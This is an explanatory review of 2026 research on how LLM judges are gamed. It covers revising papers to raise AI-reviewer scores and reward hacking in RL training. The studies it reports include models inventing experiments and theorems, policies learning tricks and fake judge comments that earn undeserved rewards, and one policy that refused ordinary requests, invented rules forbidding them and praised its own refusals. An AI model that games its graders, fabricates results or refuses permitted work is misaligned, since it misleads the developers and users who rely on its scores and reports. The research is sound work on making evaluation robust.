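The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Only the superficial edits had a statistically significant effect across all the papers, and it was slight. If every change had been a single half-point step, the average gain would have been about 0.07 points, or 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 10.

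Superficial editing raised the scores of papers the conference had rejected (d = 0.32) more than those of accepted papers (d = 0.13). Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the rejected papers' scores did not rise when the model regraded them unedited.

Letting the model fabricate helped less than superficial editing, because just as many papers' scores rose but more fell. The model mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run, and rarely invented better results. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training held it back, and that the imaginary experiments may have contradicted other parts of the paper, which could lower its score in the next review. The comparison is imperfect because the published percentages for this setting are consistent with a run on about 660 papers, not 984.

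### A search that moved them a lot

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, got a very different result. They collected more than 500 recent preprints, mostly on machine learning, that AI reviewers had given middling scores. Their method locked each paper's data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results. The editor could reword the descriptions of methods and results as long as the facts stayed the same. It could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, but not add claims that the original paper didn't support.

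Each paper went through up to eight rounds:

1. The AI reviewer writes three reviews of the current best version.
2. An agent running on the same model looks for criticisms that recur, and chooses from more than 20 kinds of edit to answer them.
3. The agent revises the paper, and the reviewer writes three reviews of the new version.
4. Another judge compares the new reviews with the reviews of the original paper.
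5. The new version becomes the current best only if its reviews are clearly more favourable and it beats the previous best on a combination of score and comments. Otherwise the agent discards it.

Three models served as reviewers, using ICLR's official guidelines:

| AI reviewer | Average score before | After | Gain | Papers that rose by a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
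| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

Averaged over the three reviewers, scores rose by 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Reviewers can give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so one step up from "reject" adds two points.

On a smaller set of papers, Yang and colleagues compared their method with three weaker ones. With Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, one rewrite of the whole paper gained 0.33 points and a search that changed only the abstract gained 0.46. An agent that revised the whole paper for eight rounds, but with a fixed set of edits and no rule for discarding bad versions, gained 0.90. The full method gained 1.53. The order was the same with Sonnet 4.5, where the gains were 0.25, 0.27, 0.55 and 1.02.

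Some kinds of edit turned up in successful rounds more often than others:

| Kind of edit | Share of rounds with this edit that produced a new best version |
|---|---|
| Repositioning the paper against related work | 49.3% |
| Expanding the discussion of existing results | 44.9% |
| Removing self-critical words | 40.0% |
| Reframing the abstract | 37.4% |
| Strengthening the list of contributions | 36.8% |
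| *All rounds* | *30.8%* |
| Formatting tables | 29.8% |
| Polishing local prose | 27.8% |
| Setting out the method in an algorithm box | 26.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that reframing works better than polishing. The pattern is suggestive, but the agent chose its edits in response to the reviews and could combine several kinds in one round, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of any one kind. There was also an exception to the pattern, as removing words such as "preliminary", which they class as a surface edit, did better than reframing the abstract.

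The edits increased praise more reliably than they reduced criticism. Comments on a paper's strengths became more favourable in 86.1% of rounds, but comments on its weaknesses became harsher in 31.6%. Of the rounds that raised the overall score, 15.8% also made the criticism harsher. Sonnet 4.5, one of the three reviewers, was also the judge that compared the reviews. Harsher criticism would matter to an author at a conference like AAAI-26, where the committee saw the AI reviewer's comments but no score.

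When the criticisms concerned real gaps in the evidence, such as tests on only one dataset, scores rose mostly in the first few rounds and levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. Reframing could therefore turn a clear rejection into a borderline one, but it usually couldn't make up for missing experiments. There were exceptions, including a paper that rose from 3 to 6 even though it tested its method on only two datasets.

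### One rewrite, or only the abstract

A single rewrite can produce a large gain. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, single rewrites raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. For each one, the writing model was given the whole paper and one AI review. Scores rose significantly in nearly all 24 combinations of four prompts, two writing models and three reviewing models. GPT-5.4 raised scores more than the older GPT-5.1 did, whichever model reviewed the result. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

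Some of the rewrites changed much more than style. The researchers read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One had a new section reporting accuracy figures for an experiment that was never run, and another had a new theorem with no proof in the original. The average gain therefore reflects both better wording and invented science.

Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, changed only the abstracts of 640 unaccepted papers, 128 for each of five conferences. In each of 32 steps, a model wrote eight paraphrases of a paper's abstract, and the AI reviewer graded the paper eight times with each one. The model then saw the paraphrases and their average scores, but no comments, before writing the next set. A filter removed versions that strayed too far from the original meaning or read unnaturally. After more than 2,000 reviews of each paper,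 the search kept the highest-scoring abstract.

The ICLR papers averaged 4.2 out of 10 with their original abstracts and 5.2 to 6.4 after the search, depending on which model did the writing. When the model generated the same number of paraphrases without seeing any scores, the average rose only to 4.6. Some of that smaller rise may be chance, since Kaneko included only papers that the AI reviewers had scored below half of the maximum. The gain beyond 4.6 came from letting the model learn from the scores.

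Li and colleagues tried a cheaper search, which cost about one dollar and took about five minutes per paper, on 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. They tested three ways of changing the abstract: a paraphrase that kept the meaning, a new abstract written from a summary of the paper, and a version that exaggerated the contribution. Each search tried about 20 abstracts and kept the best. The AI reviewer then graded the original and the winner eight times each.

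When the best of the three approaches was chosen for each paper, more than 60% of papers had a higher average score. Many of those rises could be due to chance, because each paper had three attempts. About 38% of papers passed a stricter statistical test, which a paper with three attempts would pass by chance at most 15% of the time. The papers that passed gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gains across all papers were roughly 0.5 and 0.3 points, close to the result of a single full rewrite.

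Papers that began with a clear rejection were the most likely to pass the stricter test. More than half did, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. Hatzel and colleagues also found a larger gain for rejected papers. This suggests that the authors with the strongest motive to revise for an AI reviewer are also the most likely to succeed.

Li and colleagues also tried the new-abstract approach on 20 medical papers published in *Nature Communications*. Scores rose significantly for four papers with Gemini 3 Flash, about the same rate as for the conference papers, but for only one with GPT-5.4 mini. The medical papers were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract made up only 1.5% of the text instead of 3.5%. A larger search budget may overcome some of this resistance. On one conference paper where the ordinary search found no significant gain, a budget about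 17 times as large raised the score by roughly another point.

### Why the results differ

The five studies used very different procedures:

| Study | What could change | New versions per paper | Reviews of each version during editing | Version reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzel and colleagues | Whole text, one kind of edit per round | Up to 10 | 1 | Last |
| *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* | Whole text | 1 | 1 | The only one |
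| Li and colleagues | Abstract | About 20 per approach | 6 | Best |
| Kaneko | Abstract | More than 250 | 8 | Best |
| Yang and colleagues | Everything except the evidence | Up to 8 | 3 | Best |

The most important difference is probably that the agent in the study by Yang and colleagues discarded any revision that didn't beat the best version so far, which happened in 69% of rounds. In the loop that Hatzel and colleagues ran, an edit that lowered the score stayed in the paper, and the next round built on it. Their result is a fair test of what happens when an author keeps accepting a model's suggestions, but it provides little evidence about an author who checks each new version and goes back to the old one when the score drops.

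Selection also needs stable scores. The reviewer in the Hatzel study gave each version a single, unstable score, so keeping the highest of ten would mostly have selected a lucky score, as with the eight equally good cover letters. The three studies that kept the best version averaged three, six or eight reviews, so the search could follow what the reviewer consistently scores higher.

Several reviews also help the editor decide what to change, because a criticism that appears in all three is more likely to affect the next score than one that appears by chance in a single review. The agent with a fixed set of edits had the same number of rounds and reviews as Yang and colleagues' full method, but gained only 54 to 59% as much. It could neither choose edits to suit the criticism nor discard bad versions, and each of these limits explains part of the gap.

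Wider edits also seem to help, although the evidence is weaker. In the same comparison, the search limited to abstracts gained less than a third as much as the full method. But Yang and colleagues gave it only three paraphrases in each of eight rounds, a small fraction of what Kaneko tried. With Kaneko's larger search, changing the abstract alone gained one to two points. A writer can apparently make up for a narrow choice of edits by trying many more of them.

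The size of the gains also depends on the models used. Qwen3.6-35B, which did all the editing in the Hatzel study, is much smaller than the models that achieved the largest gains, and the single rewrites suggest that a stronger writer raises scores further. Differences among reviewers are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini's scores rose less than those of the two Claude models, but they also started higher, so its papers had less room to improve before they reached the highest score that a paper with thin evidence could get. The newest reviewers in any of the studies were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger models were available by the end of 2026.

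Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. An informative next step would be to rerun the loop from the Hatzel study with the same models and papers, adding only a rule that discards a revision when the average score from several reviews falls.

### Whether the gains survive a new review

Li and colleagues regraded their winning abstracts with eight final reviews, which removes the part of a winner's score that was due to luck. Yang and colleagues don't describe a new round of reviews by the same model under the same guidelines. They appear to report the same scores they used to pick the winning versions.

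Random variation in the review scores can explain only a little of the gain. Sonnet 4, the least consistent of the three reviewers, had a standard deviation of 0.28 points when it graded the same paper repeatedly. An average of three reviews would then have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, and the highest-scoring of eight equally good versions would beat the average by about 0.23 points. The reported gain with Sonnet 4 was 1.47 points.

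This calculation covers only the noise from grading the same file repeatedly. The Claude reviewers ran at a temperature of 0.1, so three reviews of one file would naturally agree. A harmless rewording might still raise or lower the score, and the search would keep the rewordings that raised it. To measure this effect, the researchers could have put eight neutral rewordings of each paper through the same selection process.

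Tests with changed guidelines and other reviewers required new reviews, and their results suggest that the gains were not just luck. When Sonnet 4.5 graded some of the finished papers again under NeurIPS and ICML guidelines, the gains were 0.60 and 0.53 points on scales from 1 to 6. As a share of each scale's range, these are nearly as large as the 1.20-point gain that the same papers had made under ICLR's guidelines.

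Yang and colleagues also had each model review papers that the agent had revised for a different one:

| Reviewer used during editing | Gain from Sonnet 4 | Gain from Sonnet 4.5 | Gain from GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The average gain fell from 1.42 points with the original reviewer to 0.88 with a different one. Much of the remaining gain came from pairings of the two Claude models. When the new reviewer came from another company, the average gain was 0.57. The sample was probably very small, since all nine averages are multiples of one fifteenth, so the individual figures may be unreliable.

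The results of the abstract searches also depended partly on the reviewer. In Kaneko's study, the average score across the five conferences, which use different scales, rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 with others. Between a third and three fifths of the gain carried over to the other reviewers. Paraphrasing the winning papers again before review also removed part of the gain, so some of it depended on exact wording. Li and colleagues found that fewer papers passed their test when they changed the reviewer or its instructions, but those that still passed gained about as much as before.

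An author can therefore expect some benefit even without knowing which model will review the paper. Kaneko takes this as evidence that different models share weaknesses, though a real gain in clarity would also carry over from one model to another.

### Whether clearer framing is gaming

Yang and colleagues accept that clearer writing can deserve a higher score, and that clarification can't be told apart from manipulation by checking the text alone. For example, changing how a paper compares itself with related work might correct a misunderstanding or overstate the paper's novelty. They argue that the difference is whether the framing fits the science.

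The paper that rose from 3 to 6 contains changes of both kinds. It proposes a way to measure how much information survives when software simplifies complex data, and tests the method on two datasets. The original review criticised this as too few. The revised paper described the datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the new review repeated that phrase as praise, though it still mentioned the narrow testing in milder terms. The extra credit looks like bias because the evidence had not changed.

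The original review also listed the lack of an analysis of how much computation the method needs as a weakness. The revision added one to the discussion, and the criticism no longer appeared in the new review. Yang and colleagues count this as a manipulation too. But if the analysis was correct, it answered the criticism, and an author who added it at a human reviewer's request would expect the same reward.

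The separate scores that Li and colleagues collected are stronger evidence of bias. Changing the abstract raised the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation, even though a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. A standard measure of fluency did not improve. Faithful abstracts may have raised scores by helping the reviewer understand the experiments, as they would help a person, but abstracts that exaggerated the contribution also raised scores.

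*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* accepts AI help with readability and grammar but objects to unsupervised revision, because authors remain responsible for everything they submit, including any result the model invented. It also found that the rewritten abstracts and introductions became 6.5% more similar to one another. A conference might lose unusual ways of presenting ideas, even if each paper were easier to read.

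None of the five studies had human reviewers grade the edited papers, and their human checks addressed other questions. Three PhD students compared 64 of Kaneko's paraphrased abstracts with the originals and gave them average marks of 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2 for keeping the meaning. That is good evidence that the paraphrases were faithful, but the students did not judge which version made the better paper. Li and colleagues assume that experts would see no change in merit when only the abstract differs.

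Yang and colleagues had three annotators compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. Twenty of the revisions met the study's threshold for preserving the scientific content. The annotators gave the experimental set-up 1.93 out of 2 for staying the same, but the main claims and conclusions only 0.97. The revised papers therefore drew noticeably different conclusions from the same experiments. Where a revised paper draws stronger conclusions, it deserves a higher score for contribution only if the original undersold its results.

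## Whether a stronger judge ends the problem in training

The largest of the searches on research papers tried a few hundred versions of each abstract. RL runs are much bigger. In the medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 12,519 prompts and went through the set five times, so the judge graded about a million answers. Experiments from 2026 show that using a better judge, an obvious defence, usually helps, but that a judge can do well on ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit.

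### Why training presses harder than editing

RL puts more optimisation pressure on the judge than an edit loop does, partly because a trick the policy learns on one prompt carries over to later ones. The judge then rewards the trick more often, which makes the policy even more likely to use it.

Many recent experiments use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets an "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards it:

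advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question and the judge accepts or rejects each. An accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but about 0.35 if seven are accepted. A trick that fools the judge is therefore reinforced much more strongly on a hard question, where honest attempts mostly fail, than on an easy one.

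Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how many rewards a trick needs before it takes hold. They trained a small policy on mathematics problems, using judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Some of these judges accept meaningless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers calculated each trick's exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

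With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. In the main runs, a trick took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards. In an edit loop, a single success is enough to raise a document's score.

Twelve of the main runs ended in exploitation, all of them on hard problems. The trick with the highest exposure took hold first in all twelve, while the one that fooled the judge most often did so in only six. A policy will therefore not necessarily find a judge's worst flaw. However, the original policy almost never produced these tricks on its own, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training examples. Three control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

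The experiment also shows that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to safety in training. One judge had an accuracy of 0.979, while the model it was made from had an accuracy of 0.933. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one accepted it on 13%. A third judge, xVerify, has only half a billion parameters, but it accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six runs.

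### Random errors and errors that a policy can find

A judge that makes many mistakes can still be a useful source of rewards if the mistakes are random. Suppose that it passes or fails each answer. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it passes. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

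J = TPR − FPR

Gupta and Joshi explain that comparing answers within a group cancels any credit that right and wrong answers receive equally, so J determines the strength of the training signal. A judge that passes 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.4. Its signal is weaker than a perfect judge's but still favours right answers.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that random errors mostly slow training down without changing its final result, as long as J is above zero. Passing wrong answers often does more damage than failing right ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the automatic tests used as rewards for writing code. The policy's best average test score was 0.892 with a 5% error rate in each direction and 0.869 with a 30% error rate in each direction, although each figure comes from a single run.

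But LLM judges also have biases that a policy can learn to trigger. The FPR then rises during training and J falls, even though the judge hasn't changed. A stronger judge therefore has to keep J high as the policy adapts, not just start with a higher J.

### One policy trained with two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model with downloadable weights, in the other. Everything else about the training was the same. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

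Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy, according to the judge. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ wNR / Σ wN

The sums run over all the criteria for 300 test questions. Here w is the weight of a criterion in the rubric. N is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if all three panel models mark the answer as failing the criterion, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the judge newly credits four criteria worth 5, 3, 1 and 1 points, and only the one worth 5 is rejected by all three panel models, the exploitation rate is 50%.

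| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. With the strong judge, the problem was smaller and did not grow.

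The exploitation rate probably understates the problem in one way, because a single panel member's approval is enough to clear a criterion. It may overstate the problem in another, because a judge's verdict can change by chance between checks, and these changes make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. Part of the rise under the weak judge may therefore come from a shortage of real gains rather than better tricks.

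HealthBench scores provide a check that does not depend on this measure. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain but still finishing well above the starting model. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at the end. These scores also come from an LLM judge, GPT-4.1.

The two judges differed much less in a test against human experts than they did in training. On about 3,200 medical and 3,200 science verdicts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. In training, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who compared only the agreement scores might reasonably have chosen the cheaper model.

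In the same test, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so they agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did. The panel may therefore sometimes have been wrong to reject credit that GPT-OSS-120B had given, and some of the exploitation that remained under the strong judge could be measurement error. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training set-up only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs.

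Accurate grading was not enough to make the answers better overall, because the rubrics left out some important faults.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Better policies might cancel out the benefit of better judges. If safety depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy it grades, developers will need a stronger judge for every new policy, and will eventually run out of stronger judges. If the judge's own ability matters more, a good judge could remain useful for longer.

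Mahmoud and colleagues' results slightly favour the judge's own ability as the explanation. They repeated the medical training with the weak judge and two larger policies, of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel rated the larger policies' answers as better, but these policies did not exploit the judge at a noticeably higher rate.

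In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. Wang trained two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school arithmetic problems, using eight judges in 12 combinations of policy and judge. Each judge read a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say immediately whether the solution was right. The reward was the judge's adjusted probability of answering yes.

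Wang measured how badly each judge was doing with a fooled share:

fooled share = (FPR now − FPR at the start) / (1 − FPR at the start)

It is 0 if the judge passes wrong answers as often as it did before training, and 1 if it passes all of them. These are the results for the three Qwen2.5 judges, with the fooled share averaged over steps 101 to 150:

| Policy | Judge | Solutions accepted, start → step 150 | Solutions correct, start → step 150 | Fooled share |
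|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |

The judges accepted more and more solutions, but accuracy on the 200 test problems did not detectably rise in any of the 12 combinations. Accuracy collapsed with the weakest judges. The 7B judge prevented the collapse, but it still came to accept about half of all wrong solutions.

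Most of the accepted solutions were fluent but wrong. In one problem, the policy had to find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution.

In a control experiment, Wang rewarded the policies for matching the true answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 1.3 to 9.6, so the LLM judges' rewards caused its lack of progress under them. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved in such a short run whatever the reward. Even so, the rewards from some judges made it worse, reducing its accuracy to 9% or less.

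Better judges tended to be fooled less. Wang measured a judge's ability before training as the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, this ability had a correlation of −0.69 with the later fooled share (uncertainty range −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. Size was a poor guide across families, since the fooled share for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo-2.

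The judge's lead over the policy did not clearly determine how quickly exploitation began. By Wang's measure, the 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet its fooled share passed one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. Another pair chosen in advance showed the same pattern. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of a judge's lead from that of its ability statistically, because a more able judge usually also has a larger lead.

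The experiment used only one kind of problem and two to four training runs per combination, and its judges could not reason before answering. No judge was clearly weaker than its policy. One was smaller but solved nearly as many problems.

The mathematics experiment by Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team comes closer to that case, because the policy overtook its judge early in training. The policy developed cruder tricks, including comments written as if they came from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Even if a large lead over the policy isn't what protects a judge, falling behind could still make reward hacking worse.

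### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges had to answer immediately. Many current models can write out their reasoning first, so they can redo the sum or check the rubric line by line. In the mathematics experiment, turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words made it even weaker, and the policy exploited it faster.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a judge's reasoning affects training on general requests, including creative writing. Their reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some learned to give only the score, while others also learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning before scoring. They then trained three policies against these smaller judges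 for up to 1,200 steps.

The judges without reasoning had between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and policies exploited all of them. Most policies eventually received the maximum score from the judge they trained with, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Giving the 14B judge a rubric for each request, written by the reference judge, did not prevent the fall either.

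With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, scores from the reference judge kept rising. The difference was not visible in ordinary testing, where the 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the reference judge, slightly above the 4B reasoning judge's 85.9. Among 8B judges, those that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning on average also produced better policies, by the reference judge's scores, than those that wrote 200 or 43.

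However, when Liu and colleagues read the answers of one highly rated policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary requests, invented rules that supposedly forbade them, and praised its own refusals. It had learned this strategy between about steps 700 and 1,000, when its reference score began to rise quickly. The researchers checked more than 100 answers by hand and found the strategy in all of them. Adding warnings about it to the reference judge's instructions did not help.

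The strategy also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This put the small policy ahead of Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. The other two policies did not do as well on the benchmark, so training does not always produce a strategy that fools other judges. But anyone who relied on the reference judge and the benchmark would have concluded that the training was a great success.

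The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's own reasoning, so they may have shared its blind spots. Given that result, the reference scores may have risen because policies that fooled the reasoning judges also fooled the reference judge. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without showing them the reference judge's reasoning. Policies exploited these judges in the usual way, and the judges' scores rose while the reference judge's scores fell. The apparent advantage of reasoning could therefore come partly from resembling the reference judge.

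*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking. The study trained policies to write stories, using judges that compared two stories and named the better one. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on existing stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that gave only an answer produced a policy with a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the standard Elo scale corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

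The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their rating after the peak, 130 points on average compared with 60. One judge produced a better policy at step 250 of its own training, when it was 79.2% accurate, than at step 300, when it was 82.3% accurate.

The two studies may disagree because they used different reference judges. Raychev and colleagues used a 32B model that gave answers without reasoning, while Liu and colleagues used a judge that reasoned before scoring. In each study, the judges that worked like the reference judge appeared to produce the better policies. The studies also trained their judges differently, so this may not be the whole explanation. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the best stories from two of the matched settings, it preferred those from the answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm a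 real difference.

The same study's evidence for larger judges depends less on that comparison. With a 4B policy, moving from a 4B to a 14B answer-only judge raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy. However, the study again used the reference judge to measure improvement, and high ratings did not rule out formulaic writing. In one run, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

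### Why a judge without a reference rewards plausibility

A judge that isn't given the correct answer can either solve the problem itself or decide whether the answer it reads looks right. The second takes less effort, but it lets fluent mistakes through. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether this explains why policies find so many wrong answers that judges accept.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school arithmetic problems, judged its own answers without reference answers, and then trained to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou kept its accuracy low by making it answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. After two rounds of training, the judge passed 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before. When Zhou repeated the training with the true answers as the reward, accuracy rose by three percentage points and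 the judge's scores did not become more inflated.

The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy, the judge's pass rate exceeds it by

pass rate − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR)

The first term on the right is the wrong answers that pass, and the second is the right answers that fail. The gap cannot be larger than 1 − a, because only wrong answers can receive undeserved passes. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, that limit is 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured a gap of 74. When a similar policy could reason before answering, it was right about 84% of the time, so the limit was 16 points, and the measured gap was about 9. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation occurred on hard problems.

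Stronger and more varied judges caught only some of the wrong answers. Zhou gave the trained policy's answers to other models that had not been involved in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

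These figures come from the three-judge panel's best run. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. A policy trained against one judge had evidently learned to get wrong answers accepted by models from other companies, probably because all of them were assessing plausibility.

Zhou then changed only the order in which the original judge worked. When told to recompute the answer and reject when unsure, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a smaller sample. When it had to write its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of them. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it could already have caught nearly all the mistakes, but seeing a plausible solution first had stopped it from doing so.

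A more capable judge does not automatically give safer rewards. Extra capability helps most if the judge uses it to solve the problem independently. If it accepts only answers that match its own, a wrong answer can pass only when the judge has made the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its error rate in solving the problems. A judge that is poor at the task gains little from this. On programming problems, committing to a solution before grading helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge worse.

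The main experiment is an extreme case because the fixed format forced the policy to make many mistakes. Zhou repeated it with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and found significant inflation in three of five runs. The other two showed none, which suggests that a policy does not always find the judge's weakness.

### How much a better judge helps

A fixed judge is not always exploited when questions have exact answers. No policy exploited xVerify, which compared each answer with the correct one. When Zhou based the training reward on a judge's independent solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers checked over three runs. The experiments were short, but they included the conditions under which other judges failed.

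An essay or a cover letter has no exact answer to match, and it may contain claims that the judge cannot check. No judge, however capable, can tell from a cover letter alone whether the applicant really ran a rota for forty people. Giving an ordinary judge the applicant's CV as well might prevent more such mistakes than giving the letter to a stronger judge.

For tasks without an exact answer, the most encouraging result is that exploitation did not grow when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. It is uncertain how long that would last, because Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs ended before step 500, whereas the policies trained with reasoning judges took at least 700 steps to learn their most successful trick. GPT-OSS-120B is also well behind the best models available at the end of 2026. A newer judge might resist exploitation for longer, but developers would also use it to train more capable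 policies than those in these experiments.

Cost limits how far developers can rely on stronger judges. Someone revising a single letter can afford the best judge available for every round, but a training run may need a million gradings. Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run the reasoning judges as to train the policies, and Mahmoud and colleagues give cost as one reason developers still often choose weak judges.

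## Which errors get exploited and what rubrics leave out

A policy can gain undeserved points even from a strong judge, either because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important.

### Biases planted in a judge

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding one known bias to a judge and watching when RL found it. Two copies of Qwen3.5-27B read each answer. One graded it against the rubric as usual, and the other checked only for a particular feature, such as self-praise. The reward was

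reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. This is a generous bonus, because the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as success. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned from the total, but the researchers recorded the two parts separately and could see which one was rising.

The experiment covered four features: certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Each was planted in training on two kinds of task, health questions from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct, for a total of eight runs.

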